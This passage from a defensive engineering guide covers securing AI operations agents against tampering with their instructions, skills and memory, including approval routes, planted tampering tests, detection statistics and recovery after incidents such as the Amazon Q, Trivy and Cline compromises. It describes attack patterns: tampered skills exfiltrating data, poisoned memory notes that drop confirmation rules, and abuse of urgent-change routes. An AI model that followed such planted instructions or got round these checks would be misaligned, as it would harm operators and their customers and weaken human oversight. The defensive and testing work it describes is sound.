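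The agencies recommend that agents stop and ask a person when a situation is uncertain, and that some functions keep working when others fail. A harness can follow both recommendations by removing permissions source by source. If a skill fails its check, the harness can leave it out and let the agent continue. If the restart server fails its check, the harness can withhold that tool while the agent keeps reading logs. If the instruction file fails its check and no approved copy exists, the agent should lose its write permissions and stop. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency also requires a way to halt an agent quickly and return to the last known safe state.

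Reduced permissions help only if the harness also removes the suspect text. If a tampered skill stays in the context window, an agent without write access can still follow its instructions and send out any data the agent can read. The harness should start a new session, since the old one may already contain the text or something the agent wrote under its influence.

Running the last approved version of the instruction file can also be wrong, for example when the text on hold is the warning about the eastern cluster. While any change to the file awaits review, the harness could let the agent continue routine restarts but require a person to confirm each deployment. This would add a few confirmations a month if reviews are prompt.

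A better solution is to keep such warnings out of the instruction file. Any engineer on duty should be able to block deployments to a cluster in the deployment system without approval, but unblocking them should require approval. Skipping approval would be unsafe for written instructions, because even one that sounds restrictive can be harmful. For example, "Do not install updates that require a reboot" could leave a server without security fixes for months.

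### A route for routine updates

If every change needs the same approval, staff will look for ways around it. Chen and colleagues conclude that updates to an agent's own files need a separate, recognisable step. This could be a trusted program that makes all the changes, a set period for changes, or different permissions for different kinds of file. An earlier version of the study placed more weight on locking instructions and configuration, checking memory for anomalies, and keeping backups.

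Much of the frequent change in an operations agent's instructions is in values, such as names, numbers and dates. The operator can move these into a separate file and have a program check each one before the agent sees it. For example:

- The number of services the agent may restart at once must be 1, 2 or 3.
- A cluster that is closed to deployments must appear on the list of existing clusters.
- A maintenance period must end within the next 72 hours.

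The harness then inserts the values into fixed, approved sentences. No field should accept free text, because an attacker could enter a "cluster name" that contains a new instruction. The allowed ranges should also exclude values that are possible but unsafe. For example, a limit of 500 simultaneous restarts may be a valid number, but it would let a hijacked agent take down every service.

Range checks produce almost no false positives on the values they cover, since a legitimate value outside the range usually means the range needs revising. However, they miss any malicious value inside the range. For example, an attacker could remove the eastern cluster from the closed list, and the list would still be valid. To catch this, the operator can let additions to the list take effect immediately but hold removals for approval.

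An owner can approve other classes of routine change in advance, for perhaps 90 days, and a program then accepts every update that fits. The program must be able to recognise the class from the update's content. Suitable examples are a value that stays within its range, or the removal of a maintenance notice whose end date has passed. A class should never cover a new command, web address, tool or permission, or the deletion of a prohibition.

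Changes labelled as small fixes can't be assumed safe. The Amazon Q intruder labelled the malicious commits as fixes, and one reused the exact message of a genuine commit that had changed a different file. A rule based on the label would have accepted them. Returning to an earlier version also needs a restriction, even though it looks safer, because an attacker could use it to bring back a version with a known flaw. The program should accept only versions still on the approved list.

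Once a routine change has passed, the operator can release it gradually. Cloudflare now does this for most internal configuration changes, with software that watches for problems and reverses the change if it finds any. Changes can still be frequent. Cloudflare's deployment process for a single system started more than 50 times in one week. A company with several operations agents could give a new value to one agent before the rest. Gradual release protects better against mistakes than against sabotage, since an attacker can write instructions that do nothing until they reach production, as the Amazon Q code did.

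### A route for urgent fixes

Cloudflare's outages also show why urgent fixes need a separate access route. The company uses its own security products to control access to its internal tools, so a failure across its network could lock out the engineers trying to repair it. Only a handful of people had emergency access, and it worked with few tools. InfoQ (2026) reports that such circular dependencies had slowed the response to past outages. Cloudflare has since built backup access to 18 important services, and more than 200 staff practised using it in April 2026.

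If an operations agent's approval system runs on the cluster that has failed, nobody can approve the instruction that would let the agent help repair it. The team therefore needs a way to approve instructions that doesn't depend on the systems the agent manages, and should practise using it.

Moving quickly also carries risks. According to a summary of Knecht's *Code Orange*, Cloudflare's December outage came from a configuration change meant to address a vulnerability in React, a widely used library for building websites. The change was legitimate and made by authorised staff, but it still took down part of the network. An urgent route should shorten the wait for approval but keep the automatic checks that take only seconds.

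Attackers will also use the urgent route if it is easier to get through. If the normal route catches 93% of malicious changes and the urgent route catches half, attackers who can choose will get half their changes through, even if staff use the urgent route only once a month. An attacker may invent an emergency, or wait for a real one, when people are tired and expect unusual requests. The Amazon Q intruder acted on a Sunday and, according to Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury, used an automation account to avoid suspicion.

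Three requirements make this harder without adding much delay.

Someone other than the person proposing the change has to approve it, using an account that neither the agent nor any build server controls. This would have mattered for the AWS token that could both push code and approve it. A second approval need not take long. Three people reviewed the change that removed the malicious Amazon Q code, which Zenity Labs found unusual for the project, and the corrected version came out less than five hours after the merge. During an incident, two engineers already on a call could approve a one-line change in minutes.

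An urgent change should have an *expiry time* of a few hours, which someone can renew, so that a malicious change cannot become permanent unnoticed. The agencies recommend similar timers when one agent passes permissions to another. If the change gave the agent a permission, the permission should end when the time runs out. If it closed the eastern cluster to deployments, the restriction should stay in force, because reopening the cluster automatically could cause the accident that the engineer was trying to prevent. The system should then alert the people on duty until one of them renews or removes the restriction.

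On the next working day, the owner of the source compares the full change with the record of the incident. Any part the incident doesn't explain needs the same investigation as suspected tampering. The owner then approves the change through the normal route or removes it.

The operator should also limit what an urgent change can do. Blocking an action, returning to an approved version or correcting a value covers most emergencies. An agent rarely needs a new tool server or administrator permission within minutes, and when it does, a person can often do the task directly instead.

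The number of urgent changes is a useful measure of how well the normal route works. If the team makes several a week, approval probably takes too long, and the reviewer should look for changes that a program could accept in advance. For the example operations agent, the eastern cluster warning would no longer need an urgent edit once engineers could close a cluster by changing a checked value.

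## Testing the checks and recovering from missed tampering

When a check blocks a legitimate update, an engineer usually notices and either complains that the fix hasn't reached the agent or overrides the block, which leaves a record. But a malicious update that passes the check produces a log entry that looks the same as those for hundreds of harmless updates. A team that adjusts its check using only its own records will therefore tend to loosen it.

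Suppose 2 of the operations agent's 2,040 updates in a year are malicious. Skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 would flag about 128 legitimate updates and most likely catch both attacks. If the team switched to ClawHub's own engine, the false alarms would almost disappear, but the engine would probably miss both attacks. The team would see few false alarms and no known attacks, and might reasonably think the change was an improvement.

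Attackers also try to keep missed tampering hidden. In March 2026, an attacker published malicious releases of Trivy, an open-source security scanner that many companies run in their build pipelines. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) explains that the malicious code ran in the pipelines before the genuine scan. Users saw the results they expected while the code sent their credentials to the attacker.

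### Measuring both errors

A team can calculate the false positive rate from ordinary records if they are complete. For each block, the log should include the old and new text, the finding that caused the block, the version of the check, who made the decision, and whether the update turned out to be legitimate. The team also needs to count the legitimate updates that passed. An override doesn't prove that an update was harmless, so a second person should recheck some of the overridden blocks. The team should count scans that fail to finish separately, because treating them as passes would make the check look less strict than it is.

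Measuring missed tampering requires *planted tests*, which are harmless changes that resemble tampering. Chen and colleagues used inert markers and web addresses ending in `.invalid`, which never lead to a real site. Their list of 43 test operations is a good starting point. It covers memory, instructions and configuration, and the edits range from replacing a whole file to changing four bytes or fewer. Some tests delete a file or change its permissions so the agent can't read it. An agent that carries on without an unreadable file may behave as if its rules had been deleted.

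The list covers only changes that a hijacked agent makes to its existing files. An operator also needs tests for new files and for malicious text from outside publishers. The table gives one suggested test for each class of tampering.

| Class of tampering | Planted test for the operations agent |
|---|---|
| Approved file altered | Delete the rule about notifying the security channel before rotating keys |
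| New file planted | Save an AGENTS.override.md in the working folder during a build |
| Malicious from the first installation | Submit a new skill that sends logs to a `.invalid` address |
| Trusted publisher's later update | Release a restart server description that no longer tells the agent to ask before touching production |
| Agent rewrites its own files | Have the agent save a note claiming that production restarts no longer need confirmation |

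Some of these changes would be dangerous if they took effect, so the team should run them on a copy of the agent without live credentials. A test of human reviewers should look like an ordinary request and arrive during normal work. Someone outside the reviewing team should keep the list of tests, so that nobody can dismiss a real attack as an exercise. The team should also plant harmless edits that mention credentials or restarts, because otherwise a check that blocked everything would get a perfect score.

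Re-examining a random sample of passed updates can reveal problems that the planted tests don't cover, such as a skill that fetches instructions from an unlisted address. But it is a poor way to measure the miss rate, because so few passed updates are malicious. If 1 update in 1,000 is malicious and skill-vetter catches 93% of them, only about 1 in 13,000 of the updates that pass is malicious. Even if a check missed all 10 attacks in 10,000 updates, at least 99.9% of a typical sample would be harmless. The team can improve its chances of finding missed tampering by drawing extra samples from updates that add a command, web address or permission.

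### What zero misses can show

Suppose a check catches all 60 planted attacks. If its true miss rate is m and the tests are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − m)⁶⁰. That chance is 5% when m ≈ 4.9%, so a miss rate of almost 5% is still plausible at 95% confidence.

A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answer. With no misses in n tests, the upper limit is about 3/n, or 5% for 60 tests. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, and state it for n above 30 (*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, 1995).

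A team needs 299 tests without a miss to show with 95% confidence that a check misses fewer than 1% of attacks. The rule of three gives about 300. If the check misses one attack, the total rises to 473. Small test sets are easy to pass. For example, a scanner that misses 7% of attacks has a 23% chance of catching all of the first 20.

Repeating a test provides less evidence than running a new one. Chen and colleagues ran 20 harmless scenarios three times each to measure false positives, and caution that the 60 runs are not 60 independent units. If a team planted 20 different attacks three times each and the check caught them every time, the upper limit on the miss rate would be about 14%, rather than the 5% it would be for 60 different attacks. If 60 different attacks were split evenly among the five classes of tampering, each class would have only 12, so the miss rate for any one class could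 still be as high as 22% even if the check caught them all.

The upper limit is a useful warning but a misleading estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) cautions that using 95% upper limits in later decision calculations can backfire. For example, an operator might calculate expected costs using the 5% upper limit for a new check with no misses in 60 tests, but the observed 2% rate for an old check with 6 misses in 300. The new check would look worse, although it may well be better. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* similarly criticizes comparisons that mix methods, and adds that combining several upper limits compounds their pessimism. It is fairer to estimate both rates the same way and then test whether the decision changes at the upper limits.

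These statistics apply only to attacks like the planted ones. More tests make the estimate more precise but don't correct for a test set that is too easy. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) illustrates this with simulated agents whose updates were judged by an over-optimistic evaluator. At the highest level of optimism tested, a naive acceptance rule led to harm in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated campaigns, whether the sample size was 5,000 or 80,000.

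Skill-vetter, a real scanner, failed in the same way on an unfamiliar benchmark. Someone who did not build the check should therefore write some of the tests, hide them from the people who tune the check, and add newly published attacks. The team should repeat the tests whenever the scanner's underlying model changes.

### Signs that a check is badly set

Because real attacks are rare, a check isn't necessarily too strict just because a large share of its alarms are false. The signs in the table, which are inferred from how the two errors arise, are more informative.

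| Sign | Likely problem | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| One harmless feature causes most blocks | Too strict | Narrow the rule that flags it, then repeat the planted tests |
| Staff use the urgent route every week or keep shared rules in personal folders | Too strict, or approval is too slow | Let a program accept routine values and speed up review |
| Reviewers approve most flagged updates within seconds | Too many alarms for the staff available | Reduce the alarms or add reviewers |
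| Planted attacks pass the check | Too loose | Add a check suited to that class of attack, or lower the blocking threshold |
| Planted attacks are flagged but then approved | Weak review | Show the old and new text together and reduce the reviewers' workload |
| Alarms drop suddenly while updates continue as usual | The check has changed or stopped working | Run a known test and look for a new scanner version or model |
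| The agent does something its approved instructions don't explain | Possible missed tampering | Stop the agent and investigate |

A check can be too strict for one source and too loose for another, so the team should adjust it separately for each. Before loosening a rule, the team should run the same planted attacks under the old and new settings. If the new setting prevents 50 false alarms a year but misses 3 more of 60 planted attacks, the team can use the expected-cost formula to judge whether the change is worthwhile.

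### Finding and restoring a clean version

When the team discovers missed tampering, it should stop the agent and save a copy of its files and logs before changing anything. It then has to find the last version saved before the attack. Chen and colleagues point out that harmful behaviour may appear long after the corruption that caused it. A recent backup may already contain the malicious text, while a much older one may lack months of legitimate changes.

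If the malicious text has been present continuously since it arrived, the team can use binary search to find the first backup that contains it. They check the middle backup, discard the half that cannot contain the change, and repeat. About ten checks are enough for 1,000 backups. This doesn't work if an attacker made many small edits that were individually harmless, since there may be no single version in which the problem began.

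Dates and labels are poor evidence that a version is clean. The Trivy attacker redirected nearly all the version labels of the project's GitHub build action to malicious code, and Aqua Security found that each fake version carried the original author's name, dates and description. Before restoring a version, the team should compare it with a fingerprint stored where the attacker could not reach it, then read the content in case it was already malicious when the fingerprint was recorded.

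Restoring only the file where someone noticed the problem may leave the attack in place. Suppose an attacker plants a memory note claiming that production restarts no longer need confirmation. The agent copies the claim into a summary, and an engineer adds it to AGENTS.md and relaxes a setting to match. Deleting the note would not undo the other changes. The team therefore needs to restore memory, instructions and configuration to versions that belong together. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* recommends a tested recovery package that also records tool versions and any steps needed to make old memory work with the current software.

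The alternative is to remove only the malicious notes. This preserves more of the recent work but is easy to get wrong. *MemSecBench* (2026) tested repairs on agents with poisoned memory. In 86.3% of cases the repair passed the first check, but only 62.5% passed the second. Most of the additional failures came from repairs that removed the malicious memories but damaged harmless ones.

A record of where each note came from helps considerably with recovery. *memorywire* (2026) describes a test that used 30 malicious entries and scored recovery methods on removing them, keeping useful notes and preventing the entries from returning. Doing nothing and wiping the memory both scored zero. Content scanners scored only 0.036, because the entries were plausible false statements without obvious signs of an attack. Records of origin were the most effective recovery aid tested, though memorywire's developers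 also built the benchmark. For the operations agent, each note should record the session that produced it and the documents the agent had read, so that the team can find everything derived from a malicious page.

Even a careful search can miss copies. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends that a recovery report list what the team repaired and tested, what it could not inspect, and what remains uncertain. An engineer who later sees the same odd behaviour can then reopen the investigation.

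### Replacing credentials and reviewing the agent's work

Restoring clean files doesn't help if the attacker still has a working key. The team should assume that every credential the tampered agent could read was stolen, and replace each one from a machine the agent could not reach.

In February 2026, the makers of the coding agent Cline learned that attackers could have obtained their publishing credentials. Rizwan (2026) reports in *Post-mortem* that the team replaced two of them but deleted the wrong token for the npm package registry. A management page showed no active tokens, but the exposed one still worked. Eight days later, someone used it to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool, which remained the current release for about eight hours. The added script installed OpenClaw and did no other harm. The team now confirms a replacement by testing the credential itself,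 as any operator should.

Trivy's maintainers also replaced credentials on 1 March after an earlier break-in, but the replacement was incomplete. The attacker used credentials that still worked to publish the malicious releases on 19 March, and had access again on 22 March. A notice from ADGM, Abu Dhabi's international financial centre, attributes the second attack to the failure to replace all the credentials at once. If maintainers replace credentials one at a time, an attacker who still has a working one may be able to read the new ones.

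The team then reviews everything the agent has done since it first loaded the malicious text. For the operations agent, this includes restarts, cloud changes, new accounts, merged code and data sent outside the company. The logs must come from systems the agent could not edit. In Cline's review, for example, staff checked every release from nearly two months across four distribution channels and compared the npm packages with their source code file by file.

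Restarting the agent creates another risk, because a restored agent may not remember what it has already done. *Always-On Agents* (2026) warns that such an agent may repeat a payment or restore a permission that someone has revoked. Only 27 of the 435 works in that survey included any way to roll an agent back. The operator should keep a list of completed irreversible actions outside the restored files, and have the harness check it before the agent takes an irreversible action.

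### How well backups work

Chen and colleagues tested recovery in the July 2026 version of their study. They applied eight kinds of attack to four types of agent, with backups at four intervals. All 640 recovery attempts restored the damaged files. But the researchers assumed that something had already detected the attack, so this result doesn't measure how often an operator would discover one.

Restoring a backup also discarded legitimate work done since the backup was made. The operations agent lost an average of 4 writes when backups were made every 5 file events, and 35 when they were made every 60. The other agents' records were too short to test the longer intervals properly.

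A ninth attack deleted the agent's main memory file and wiped the backups. None of those 80 attempts succeeded.

The current version of the study no longer includes the figures of 4 and 35, so they are best treated as a rough illustration. It instead compares backups stored under the agent's account with backups the agent cannot change. Both worked after an ordinary attack, but only the protected backups survived an attack that also tried to destroy them. The protected backups restored the exact original files in all eight attacks tested. Each restoration lost one legitimate update because the researchers had added exactly one after the backup.

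An agent can lose more notes because an attack was discovered late than because backups were infrequent. If an agent writes 150 memory notes a month and is backed up daily, about five notes are at risk when the team discovers an attack immediately. If discovery takes three weeks, restoring a clean version discards about 105 notes, however often the agent was backed up. The operator should keep backups for several months and separately save the notes written after the clean version, so that someone can check them and restore the useful ones.

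### How recovery changes the cost of a miss

Good recovery reduces M, the loss from missed tampering, by shortening the disruption and making repairs cheaper. It doesn't affect the check's recall or the cost of a false positive. Suppose tested backups halve the loss from a missed attack on the production agent with fewer permissions, from $100,000 to $50,000. With skill-vetter and 10 attacks in 10,000 updates, the expected cost falls from about $86,000 to $51,000.

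A lower M can also justify a less strict check, but only if recovery can undo most of the damage. For the agent that could do $1 million of damage, skill-vetter would be cheaper than skill-scanner only if recovery reduced the loss to below about $137,000. That is unlikely if most of the loss comes from leaked customer records or deleted data with no separate backup.

Restoring the agent's files from a backup cannot undo a data leak, a payment or an outage that customers have already experienced. Replacing a stolen key stops further use of that key, but not the use of data someone has already copied with it. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* recommends identifying irreversible actions before enabling an update and controlling them more strictly. For example, the operations agent could restart a test service without asking, but should need a person's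 confirmation to delete a database, even when every instruction source has passed its checks.
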